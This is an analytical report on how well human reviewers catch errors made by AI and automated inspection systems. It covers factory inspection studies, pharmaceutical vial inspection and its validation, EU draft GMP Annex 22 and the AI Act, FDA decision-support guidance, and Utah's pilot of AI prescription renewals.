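Factory inspectors usually decide only whether a part is good or defective, a narrower question than physicians face when they check a draft. Even so, inspectors who work without AI make many mistakes, which limits how much they can correct when a model sends them the images it is unsure of.

### How well inspectors do alone

In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories tested 82 inspectors from the American nuclear weapons industry on a set of 140 parts that included eight kinds of defect. The inspectors rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly more than the 80% See gives as the average across industry. They also rejected 35% of the acceptable parts, far more than inspectors normally do.

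*Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), a set of slides from before the experiment ended, describes inspectors checking foil tabs for components critical to both detonation and safety. They looked for folds, tears, fingerprints and similar flaws, and spent about a minute on each tab. In the early data, their accuracy ranged from about 10% for some kinds of defect to 90% for others. See's review of inspection research since the 1950s found that error rates of 20% to 30% were common and that no defect was detected by every inspector.

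Suppose a model sends 1,000 doubtful parts to an inspector with See's average rates, and 100 of them are defective. Using her own judgment, she would miss 15 defective parts and reject 315 good ones. If the model had been wrong about 200 of these parts, her review would have increased the number of errors from 200 to 330. A factory might still prefer her decisions, because discarding a good foil tab does far less harm than putting a faulty one in a weapon.

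The experiment also tested a second review based on inspectors' own uncertainty. Inspectors rated their confidence in each decision, and a second inspector re-examined 40 parts that an earlier inspector had judged with low or medium confidence. According to the 2014 slides, this might improve accuracy, but See concluded in the final results that it was neither an effective nor an efficient way to do so.

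Differences between kinds of defect probably explain this. If only one inspector in ten notices a certain fold, the other nine may confidently pass the part, so it never reaches a second inspector. If the part does reach one, she will probably miss the fold too. The method would then fail because inspectors are confident in their errors and because both miss the same defects.

### Tool wear: the spread of 30 predictions

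Metal-cutting machines use small replaceable inserts that wear down when friction rubs away their sides (flank wear), particles break off their edges (chipping), or metal from the workpiece sticks to them (built-up edge). In *An Uncertainty-based Human-in-the-loop System for Industrial Tool Wear Analysis* (2020), Treiss, Walk and Kühl of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology describe an early system that marks this wear on photographs and sends the ones it probably marked wrong to a person, who marks them again. The toolmaker Ceratizit supplied 213 photographs of inserts that its customers had used until the end of their life.

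The system uses Monte Carlo dropout:

1. A network processes the same photograph 30 times, and each time the units in some of its layers have a 50% chance of being off.
2. For each pixel, the software averages the 30 sets of probabilities and chooses the likeliest class, which is either background or one of the three kinds of wear.
3. It calculates the entropy of the averaged probabilities. If they are 97% for background and 1% for each kind of wear, the entropy is 0.24 bits. If they are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, it is 1.72 bits, close to the maximum of 2.
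4. It averages the entropy over all pixels of each predicted class, which gives one figure for flank wear, one for chipping and one for built-up edge.
5. A linear regression uses these three figures to predict how closely the marked areas match those an expert would mark.
6. The photographs with the worst predicted match go to a person, who marks the wear by hand.

As in the Dutch mammogram study, the entropy comes from averaged probabilities, so it does not measure the spread of the 30 predictions directly.

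The match in step 5 is the Dice coefficient, calculated separately for each class:

Dice = 2 × (pixels marked by both) / (pixels marked by the model + pixels marked by the expert)

If the model and the expert each mark 100 pixels as flank wear and 70 of those pixels overlap, the coefficient is 0.7. On 51 test photographs, the network scored 0.70 for flank wear, 0.60 for built-up edge and 0.24 for chipping. It classified 97.7% of pixels correctly, but that figure is misleading because 93.9% of the pixels in the data were background.

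The same imbalance affected the uncertainty signal. The average entropy of a whole photograph correlated only weakly with the quality of the result (−0.34), and the correlation was not statistically significant. When Treiss and colleagues calculated the entropy separately for each kind of wear, the correlations with the match for that kind ranged from −0.82 to −0.93. A small, doubtful patch of chipping hardly changes the average of an image that is mostly background. Any system that inspects for small defects using a single uncertainty figure for the whole image could therefore fail to send the right images to a person.

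The researchers estimated the gain from human labelling by fitting the regression on 30 of the test photographs and simulating review of the other 21. Sending the photographs with the worst predicted match for review improved the overall result more than sending the same number chosen at random. The paper shows the size of this advantage only in a graph.

No person reviewed the photographs in this simulation. It assigned a perfect Dice coefficient of 1 to each photograph sent to the simulated expert, so even random review was bound to help. If the 21 photographs were typical of the test set, with an average of 0.63, relabelling a third of them at random would have raised the average to about 0.75.

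Real experts would not reach a score of 1. When Ceratizit's specialists made the reference labels, at least two of them had to discuss each unclear case, and the photographs with high model uncertainty may often be unclear to experts too. The simulation is fair evidence, though from very few images, that the uncertainty signal can find bad predictions, but it did not test how well a person would correct them. Treiss and colleagues expect such systems to help where experts outperform the software, and they give industrial quality control as an example. See's results are a reason to check whether experts do outperform it on each kind of defect.

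### R4VR: uncertainty, explanations and a second model

R4VR is a framework for systems in which a mistake could be very costly. The developer works through reliability, validation and verification, and the user then goes through verification, validation and reliability, so the initials spell one R, four Vs and another R. *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* adds a stage for collecting data and applies the method to a public collection of steel-surface photographs, which show either no defect or one of four kinds:

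1. To collect data, operators label images during normal production. An image counts as good unless the operator marks a defect. A simple model soon begins to suggest labels, and developers retrain it as more arrive. In the steel example, which imitated this process with images whose labels were already known, reaching 975 labelled images took about 460 manual labels.
2. For reliability, developers train two different networks, each on a random half of the training images. They add Monte Carlo dropout to measure uncertainty and heatmaps that highlight the areas behind each prediction. They set each uncertainty limit near the top of the range that is normal for correct predictions.
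3. For validation, they run both networks on further images and study those with high uncertainty or conflicting predictions. They look for a common cause and retrain the networks to deal with it.
4. For verification, they define the conditions in which the system may be used, such as the type of image, the kinds of defect and the range of brightness.
5. In production, operators get the images with high uncertainty or conflicting predictions, and also any image that does not meet these conditions.

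In the first round, the networks had accuracies of 85% and 88% on the test images. The warnings flagged 1,665 images, and about 34% of these were unusually bright, dark or unevenly lit, compared with 2.4% of the rest. After the researchers retrained the networks with artificially altered images, accuracy rose to between 97% and 98%.

In the final test, the combined system classified 96% of the images correctly, and the warnings missed only six of its errors. Four of the six were images of sound steel, and the other two, about 0.03% of all test images, showed defective steel that would have passed inspection. The percentages imply roughly 6,700 test images and 270 errors, so the warnings caught about 98% of the errors, compared with 70% in the invented routing example earlier.

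The figure is probably too favourable, because the researchers used the same test images to find the networks' weaknesses and to measure the improvement. They had already learned that lighting was a problem in these images and corrected for it. A factory would need to test the system on new images to learn how many errors the warnings miss. It would also need to know how many images the final system flags. The paper gives this number only for the first round, when the warnings would have sent about a quarter of the images to an operator.

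An earlier version of the work shows how a small test can miss confident errors. Wiggerthale and Reich (2025) report in *Human in the Loop Visual Inspection for Safety Critical Systems* that the warnings caught every wrong prediction and that no defective part would have passed. But they had set aside only 144 images to look for weaknesses, and at the reported accuracy of 98.65%, a set of that size would contain about two errors. Every image in the collection also showed defective steel, and the networks only had to name the kind of defect, so they could not pass a defective part as good. In the larger collection, which included sound steel, the system passed two defective pieces.

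### What the second model and the heatmaps add

The two networks could catch each other's mistakes only when they made different ones. The first round on the larger collection produced 2,921 warnings for 1,665 images, so many images triggered more than one. That overlap is reassuring when an image is plainly doubtful, but it also means the second network found fewer additional problems than the number of warnings suggests. Both networks had learned from similar photographs, and poor lighting could cause errors in both.

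The researchers used heatmaps to check about 5,000 images without a warning and found 67 in which the networks had not focused on the defect. This is practical during development, but in production it would amount to reviewing every image.

Labels collected during production can also contain operators' mistakes. If operators miss 15% of defects, as See's inspectors did, the images of those defects are labeled as good parts in the training data. The model could then learn to pass the same defects confidently, so they would no longer be sent to an inspector. R4VR calls for regular manual checks of some unflagged images, but an operator who overlooks such a defect once may overlook it again. A factory could reduce this risk by checking some of its labels with measurements or with tests that do not rely on sight.

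The steel experiment also involved no inspectors. The researchers judged the validation images themselves because, they said, most people can recognise the defects. They counted six missed errors by treating every flagged error as corrected. If inspectors corrected 85% of the roughly 264 flagged errors, about 40 would remain, far more than the six that were not flagged. For this system, reviewers' accuracy could matter much more than further improvement in the uncertainty signal.

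### Circuit boards and the confirmation station

Electronics factories have long combined machine inspection with human review. In automated optical inspection, cameras photograph an assembled circuit board under controlled lighting. Software compares each component and solder joint with a reference image or a set of permitted values, and flags any part that seems missing, misplaced or badly soldered. A flagged board goes to a confirmation station, where an operator looks at the spot and either confirms the defect or dismisses the alarm.

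The operator sees the boards that raise an alarm, however sure the machine is about them, and none that it has passed. She can save good boards from repair or scrap, but she cannot find a defect that raised no alarm, and she may dismiss a real defect that did. Compared with rejecting every board that raises an alarm, her review therefore cannot reduce the number of missed defects and may increase it.

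A confirmation station, where an operator checks the boards a machine has flagged, reduces waste. Suppose a line makes 10,000 boards, of which 50 are defective, and the machine flags 48 of these along with 600 good ones. Without the station, the factory would needlessly reject or repair the 600 good boards. The operator can prevent most of this waste, but the value of her work also depends on how many of the 48 real defects she dismisses.

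*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in which workers approved or rejected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. They also saw an image of a faultless board for comparison. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to see only the score and others to see the score with a heatmap of the suspicious areas.

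The 48 workers in the analysis had an average of 13.8 years' experience. Those who saw only the score detected 82% of the defective boards, while those who also saw a heatmap detected 93%. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

The AI correctly flagged 26 of the 28 defective boards. Going by the published rates, workers who saw only the score dismissed about 17% to 19% of these correct alarms, while workers who saw the heatmap dismissed about 7%. On the invented production line, workers with only the score would miss about 8 or 9 defects and workers with the heatmap about 3, in addition to the 2 that the machine had passed.

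The lower rate may be the better guide to a confirmation station that shows the operator where the alarm is. But about nine in ten of the AI's alarms in the experiment were correct, compared with only 7% on the invented line. Radiologists seem less willing to recall women when cancer is rare, and an operator who has dismissed dozens of false alarms in a row may likewise dismiss real defects more often than the Siemens workers did.

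### Heatmaps helped factory workers more than radiologists

Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one lesion. Again, one group saw only an AI score and the other also saw a heatmap. The table shows how often each group overruled the AI. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

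| Reviewers and what they saw | Wrong AI results overruled | Correct AI results overruled | Reviewers' error rate | Error rate of the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 86.4% | 6.5% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 96.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Radiologists, score only | 57.7% | 27.6% | 29% | 10% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 50.8% | 17.9% | 21% | 10% |

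The first two columns of figures correspond to *d* and *h* in the formula for remaining error when a reviewer sees every case. Factory workers who saw only the score corrected most of the AI's errors, but they still made more than twice as many errors as the AI alone. The AI was right about 195 of the 200 boards, so workers could correct only 5 errors, and they introduced about 13 by wrongly overruling 6.5% of its correct results. The heatmap helped mainly because workers who saw it wrongly overruled fewer correct results.

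The heatmap also kept radiologists from overruling many of the AI's correct results, but it did not help them recognise its errors. They overruled 50.8% of its wrong results with the heatmap and 57.7% without it, a difference that may be due to chance. If the difference is real, a heatmap can make wrong results more convincing as well as correct ones.

The radiologists' review may still be useful despite its higher overall error rate. They detected 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, both with and without the heatmap, whereas the AI alone detected 71.4%. Most of their additional errors were false alarms on healthy X-rays. A hospital might accept these false alarms for a disease that is dangerous to miss, but it would need to weigh the cost of further scans against the benefit of finding more lesions.

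Differences between the two tasks may explain why factory workers gained more. Good circuit boards of the same type look nearly identical, so a worker can compare the highlighted spot with the reference image. The radiologists had no such reference, and healthy chests can look quite different from one another. The AI was also more accurate on the boards, so following it was a better policy there.

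Both results for wrong AI output are based on very few images, since the published detection and accuracy rates imply that the AI was wrong about five boards and five X-rays. Many people judged each image, but other AI errors might have been harder or easier to recognise. The boards were also defective far more often than in normal production, and Senoner and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that this could have changed what participants expected to see. They consider the effect on the comparison small because both groups saw the same images.

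Workers had 35 minutes to inspect 200 boards, a limit the researchers chose to match normal production conditions, and 6 of the 56 workers did not finish. The researchers excluded them from the main analysis, along with two others who had approved every board. The conclusions held when the researchers included such participants, but a factory cannot exclude inspectors who fall behind or approve everything.

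The heatmap's benefit did not depend on expertise in electronics. When people recruited online did the same task, the heatmap raised their detection rate by 11.3 percentage points, about as much as it did for the factory workers. This suggests that the heatmap helped largely by showing people where to look, and less by letting experts compare the AI's reasoning with their own knowledge. Such help is useful when the AI has marked the right place, but if the AI misses a defect completely, the heatmap may mark the wrong place or nothing at all.

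In *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, Haag (2025) combined the results of many experiments and found that people did better with explainable AI, but that the explanations were not the decisive reason. The measured effect of explanations also varied with the studies' risk of bias. The large gain at Siemens may therefore be specific to tasks where a defect is visible as a difference from a reference image.

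The Siemens experiment did not test routing by uncertainty either, because workers judged all 200 boards. It is still the strongest evidence here about factory review, because the workers were experienced. A direct test would send such workers only the boards the AI was unsure about and compare the result with the AI's decisions alone.

### What production trials still have to measure

Recent factory designs, including the Philips shaver system, have not yet provided that test. *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* was written without access to a production line, and it leaves open questions about speed, throughput and operator acceptance.

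Sandia National Laboratories, where See did her research, also plans to use AI in inspection. Its *AI's eyes to help with component inspections* describes a project that scans ceramic billets, the blocks from which technicians make weapon components, and keeps a person in the loop. Technicians currently search for tiny defects with a microscope and a small light. Finding a flaw in the billet would save the cost of turning it into a component that later fails inspection. This is the laboratory's own account of what it hopes to gain, not independent evidence that the reviewers will catch the AI's errors.

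To establish that, a trial would need to record the model's prediction, the inspector's decision, and the result of a later, more reliable test of the part. It would also need to test a sample of the parts that nobody reviewed. Cutting open or stress-testing a few ceramic or steel parts that had passed could reveal flaws that neither the camera nor the inspector could see.

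## Inspection of injectable medicines and the European draft rules on AI

Manufacturers of injectable medicines already test how often their inspectors miss defects, and they check samples of the units that a machine has passed. According to ECA Academy's *The Role of Visual Inspection in the Release of Parenterals*, European and American standards require them to inspect every unit in a batch of sterile injectables. They look for particles, as well as cracks and faulty seals, which can let in bacteria. Samples alone would miss most of these defects. If 20 vials in a batch of 10,000 contain a particle, a random sample of 200 will include, on average, fewer than one of them. RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, reports that many recalls over particles led the US Food and Drug Administration to draft guidance on the problem.

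Even full inspection misses some defects. USP, which publishes the American standards, says that inspectors do not reliably detect particles of 50 to 150 micrometres.

### Manual, semi-automated and automated inspection

In manual inspection, a person looks at each unit for about 5 seconds against a white background and 5 seconds against a black one, turning it gently to stir up particles without creating air bubbles. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), a guide by industry specialists, recommends a break after 30 minutes, or about 180 vials, and no more than four hours of inspection in total.

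An inspector must pass a test on a kit of good and defective units before she may inspect injectable medicines. She must find every critical defect, such as a crack, and a set share of the major defects, which alter the medicine's content or function. She may reject only a limited share of the good units, for example 5% to 10%. She repeats the test at least once a year.

Some regulators expect this test to account for tiredness at the end of a shift. Posset and colleagues object that exam nerves counteract tiredness, and that proper breaks should prevent it. But if nerves hide the effect of tiredness, the test may overstate how well the inspector performs on an ordinary afternoon.

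In semi-automated inspection, a conveyor carries the units past the inspector and rotates them under brighter light, often with magnification. This requires more concentration than manual inspection, so the inspector typically takes more frequent breaks.

Fully automated machines use cameras and software to sort the units. The cameras can detect much smaller particles than people can, so they reject many units that an inspector would pass, according to ECA Academy's *Automated Visual Inspection*. They may also misclassify air bubbles as particles. PharmTech, a trade magazine, notes that people are slower but tolerate normal variation in moulded containers better.

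A new machine may need a long period of adjustment. Conference slides from PDA (2024), an association for the injectable-medicines industry, describe one that rejected more good vials than expected in production. The presenters needed data from about 30 batches before they could solve the problem.

### Rejected units and the grey channel

Posset and colleagues advise against re-inspecting rejected units, even though many of them may be good. In an invented example, a machine inspects 100,000 vials, of which 200 are defective, and rejects 150 of the defective vials along with 1,850 good ones. If inspectors who detect 80% of defects re-inspected the rejects, they would save most of the good vials but return 30 defective ones to the batch. In electronics, the operator at a confirmation station re-inspects rejected boards, because a wrongly passed board usually does less harm than a wrongly passed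 vial.

People may re-inspect units when the machine's result is unclear. The machine sends these to a separate "grey channel". They include units with air bubbles, units with small marks that the cameras cannot classify, and units that were in the machine when it stopped. People usually re-inspect them only once.

The grey channel is a form of routing by uncertainty, and it has an advantage over most medical versions because the second inspection uses evidence that the machine did not have. If a vial rests for a while, bubbles disappear but particles remain. A radiologist who reviews an uncertain mammogram often has only the same image that the AI analysed.

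In the example, the machine does not reject 50 of the defective vials. Suppose it sends 30 of them to the grey channel and accepts the other 20. If an inspector finds 24 of the 30, 26 defective vials remain in the batch, including 20 that no person has seen.

To check for such misses, inspectors examine a random sample of the accepted units from every batch. The sample may contain no critical defects, but the limits for major and minor defects are less strict. If the sample exceeds a limit, the manufacturer should re-inspect all the accepted units and then take a second sample with tighter limits. The re-inspection may need a different method, because a machine that missed a kind of defect once is likely to miss it again.

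Sampling offers little protection for a single batch. With 26 defective vials among about 98,000, a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 92% of the time. But over a year, sampling can measure how many defects the process misses. ECA Academy's *New Q&A concerning Visual Inspection* describes a manufacturer that checks up to 30,000 vials a year for some products. At the same defect rate, 30,000 vials would include about eight with missed defects.

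### The Knapp method

Before a manufacturer relies on a machine, it has to show that the machine detects defects at least as well as people do. The usual test is a method that Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner published in 1980. La Vague's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how the drug company LEO Pharma used it at a French site:

1. Staff put together a test kit in which 10% of the units contain a known particle.
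2. Five inspectors each inspect the whole kit ten times, which gives 50 decisions per unit.
3. The share of inspections in which people reject a unit is its detection rate. Units below 30% belong to the "accept zone", those from 30% to just under 70% to the "grey zone", and those at 70% or more to the "reject zone".
4. The machine inspects the same units repeatedly.
5. Staff calculate the average detection rate for the units in the reject zone, once for people and once for the machine. The machine passes if its average is at least as high.

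The grey zone contains test units that people reject only some of the time, while the grey channel contains production units that the machine could not classify.

Here is an invented example with seven defective units. For simplicity, people and the machine each inspect every unit ten times.

| Defect | Rejections by people | Rejections by the machine | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large glass particle | 10 | 10 | Reject |
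| Rubber particle | 9 | 10 | Reject |
| Fibre | 9 | 5 | Reject |
| Steel particle | 8 | 10 | Reject |
| Plastic particle | 7 | 9 | Reject |
| Small glass particle | 5 | 9 | Grey |
| Very small glass particle | 2 | 8 | Accept |

People rejected the five units in the reject zone in 43 of 50 inspections, or 86%. The machine rejected them in 44 of 50, or 88%, so it passes. Its better results on the two units with smaller glass particles do not count because those units are outside the reject zone.

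The machine passes even though it found the fibre only half the time and people found it nine times out of ten. An average can hide this kind of weakness. Posset and colleagues recommend comparing results for each category of defect, which would reveal it if fibres had their own category.

Ten inspections per unit also leave much to chance. A particle that people would detect 60% of the time in the long run belongs in the grey zone, but it has a 38% chance of at least seven rejections in ten inspections, which would put it in the reject zone. With 50 inspections, the chance of reaching 70% falls to about 10%. The required number of inspections depends on how many units are in the reject zone:

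inspections = *N* / units in the reject zone

*N* comes from published statistical tables. If people and the machine both average 88%, *N* is 914, so a kit with 80 such units needs 12 inspections and a kit with 30 needs 31. A kit with only five, as in the example, would need 183.

A machine can also reject a defective unit for the wrong reason. LEO Pharma's product may contain harmless bubbles, so staff checked the images to see whether the machine had rejected each defective unit because of its particle. The first tests produced about 4,000 image sequences, so the company looked for a way to reduce the number of inspections. In the NHS mammography study, the AI similarly flagged some women who had cancer but marked the wrong place.

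The human standard depends on the share of defective units in the test kit. Inspectors become more inclined to reject units when too many are defective, just as radiologists who see many cancers become more inclined to report one. Posset and colleagues therefore limit defective units to 25% of the kit and say that 10% is typical. Defects are usually rarer in production, so inspectors may detect a smaller share of them there, and a machine that matches their test result could do better than the inspectors it replaces.

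The Knapp method does not measure how well people sort the grey channel. Results for the easily visible particles in the reject zone are a poor guide to this, because units go to the grey channel when they are hard to classify. Posset and colleagues say that validation should cover the whole process, including the second, human inspection. A manufacturer could add known defective units to the grey channel and count how many the inspectors pass. A deep-learning system needs the same test, because a low rate of false rejects by the software does not show how many defects remain after human re-inspection.

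### What the draft Annex 22 requires

In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, published draft rules on AI for consultation. The rules would become an annex to the European guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies to critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Using software to accept or reject vials would be a critical use.

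For such uses, the draft allows only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. It also excludes generative AI, including large language models. Read literally, the requirement for identical output could rule out Monte Carlo dropout, unless the developer fixes its random choices in advance. Generative AI may be used for non-critical tasks if qualified staff are responsible for checking that its output is suitable.

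The draft contains little on uncertainty. Where applicable, the system should log a confidence score for each result during testing. Manufacturers should also set a threshold so that the model classifies a unit only when this is suitable. If confidence is very low, they should consider having the model label the result "undecided". The draft does not give a value for the threshold, require calibrated scores or specify what should happen to an undecided unit. In vial inspection, the obvious place for such a unit would be the grey channel. A defective vial that the model accepts with high confidence would still go to the patient unless sampling found it.

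The rules on human review apply where a model informs an operator's decision and the manufacturer has tested the model less for that reason. The description of the model's intended use should include the operator's responsibility. The manufacturer should monitor the operator's training and "consistent performance" as it would for any manual process, and keep records of the review. Depending on the risk and on how thoroughly the model was tested, the manufacturer may need to review or test every output.

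The draft rule treats the reviewer as part of the system, so her performance also needs evidence. But an inspector can be consistent without being accurate. If she passes the same kind of crack every time, only units with known defects would reveal her mistake. The draft does not specify how to measure her performance, although manufacturers of injectables already have test kits for this purpose. It is also unclear whether the rule would cover an inspector who reviews vials that a fully tested model left undecided.

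Other requirements address weaknesses in the Knapp example. A model's acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, so the manufacturer must know how well its inspectors perform. Test data should include all relevant subgroups, such as types of defect, with enough examples of each to give reliable results. Staff should also review which features led to the model's decisions. A heatmap, for instance, could show that the model had reacted to a bubble. Physical units used for training should generally not be reused in the final test.

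Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a case in which people approved every AI output and still missed errors. A client of Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, used AI to rate the risk of deviations from normal production. The model was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the client also used it at a packaging site. Words that the model associated with risk, such as "sterile", did not appear there, so it rated every deviation as low or medium risk, including some that should have been high. Each rating looked plausible to the quality team, and the error became visible only when the client compared several months of ratings by site.

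This account comes from one consultant and includes no figures, but it describes a kind of error that reviewers are unlikely to find by checking single cases. The draft rules would require manufacturers to monitor whether the data a model receives still match its intended use, and such monitoring might have exposed the problem earlier.

### Status in late 2026

Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online, and the consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments. ECA Academy's *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that the European Medicines Agency's inspectors planned to give the Commission a final text by the end of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the planned publication date.

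The exclusion of generative AI and other variable models may change. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, asked in its comments for rules, instead of a ban, on using learning and probabilistic models in critical applications. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, a page about its summer 2026 workshop on the annex, the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI, and the agency was still considering the implications. It asked experts how much human review would still be necessary if software guardrails checked a model's output, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

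Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, thinks the ban may not survive, but that its removal would matter little because language models would still conflict with other parts of the draft. For example, a manufacturer that does not know what data a model was trained on cannot prove that its test cases were new to the model.

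## Rules that rely on human review, and the dispute over keeping it

The draft Annex 22 would require drug manufacturers to monitor how well their reviewers perform. An American law and a broader European one also rely on human review, but neither requires anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

### The American exemption for advice a clinician can check

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's non-binding guidance on the exemption, lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

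1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces and continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgment.
4. It lets her review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

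Mammography AI is therefore a device even if two radiologists read every exam. But for a tool that works from a patient's written record, the exemption can depend on whether a clinician can check the advice.

To make independent review possible, FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, method, data and test results in plain language. The output should also show the clinician what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify as non-device software, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check it, and FDA notes that automation bias increases under time pressure. A sepsis alarm would probably remain a device for this reason.

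A developer can meet these recommendations without showing that clinicians notice the software's errors. FDA adds only that some developers may need to run usability tests. Showing the basis for a recommendation may make a wrong one more persuasive. The 46 physicians in the experiment described earlier resisted the model's wrong advice far less often when it came with a citation. A source helps only clinicians who have time to read it and know enough to see that it does not support the advice.

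FDA revised the guidance twice in January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency issued the 6 January version without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. A 29 January version replaced it. According to the National Law Review, the revision removed most of the language under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the condition on recommendations. Time pressure now counts mainly against meeting the condition on independent review.

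Under the new guidance, FDA also does not intend to enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A clinician who gets a single recommendation has to think of the alternatives herself, while a ranked list would show them to her.

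### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

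The law does not generally require a person to check each output, so Article 14 alone would not rule out a design in which AI clears some mammograms without a radiologist. The law also does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Awareness of automation bias is weak protection. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice misled even physicians who had taken a course on AI.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as emergency triage, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The later date applies to most of the medical systems described here.

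### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether it can withdraw physician review in stages. Since January 2026, an AI chatbot from Doctronic has processed prescription renewals for about 190 common drugs. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as Doctronic keeps to the contract.

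A patient proves her identity and photographs her prescription label. The software checks a pharmacy database and asks her about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. It then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) are less strict:

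| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same figures for the first two phases. The difference from the press version is large, because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs averages little more than one patient per drug. A fault in how the software handles one drug might never appear while physicians are still checking every renewal. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%.

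Spot checks in the last phase would be slow to reveal such a rate. If the software approved 1,000 renewals a month and 10 of them were dangerous, a sample of 5% to 10% would include, on average, at most one of the dangerous ones.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

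The 97% agreement rate is generous, because the second physician saw only cases in which the first had not agreed with the AI. If the first physician wrongly approved a renewal, nobody checked it again, so the second review could only raise the rate. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, although the state has started an independent review. The 9% figure is more useful for the later phases, in which patients would have the drug before any physician could ask for more information.

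Physicians considered 69% of the AI's escalations on clinical grounds appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more cases. This would save physicians work, but it might also let through some cases that they agreed needed human review. The same article reports that Doctronic would sample 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires a review of every case in that phase.

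Agreement can also be high because the physician and the AI lack the same information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a pharmacy database records which drugs a patient has collected, but may not show new kidney disease, falling blood pressure or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The physicians judged renewals using the information the AI had gathered. If neither knows that a patient's kidneys are failing, both may approve a dose that has become dangerous, and the case counts as agreement.

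The office nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their medical records. It argued that ordinary renewals are often made with little information too. Pharmacists in most states may extend some prescriptions without reaching the prescriber, and a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. The list of drugs also excludes those that need routine laboratory tests. These are fair points, but the memorandum concedes that a full record matters most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers.

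The memorandum also proposes stricter routing for riskier drugs. For example, a patient who takes the blood thinner apixaban and reports unusual bruising would go to a physician however confident the AI was. Doctronic would have to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Rules like these can catch some errors that the AI makes with high confidence, because they do not depend on that confidence.

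### Who answers for a renewal

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started and asked the state to suspend it at once. Its members argued that each refill is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials refused on the grounds that a physician still reviewed every renewal, but that argument holds only for the first phase.

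Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's AI office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Without these changes, a patient harmed by an unreviewed renewal might have struggled to hold anyone responsible.

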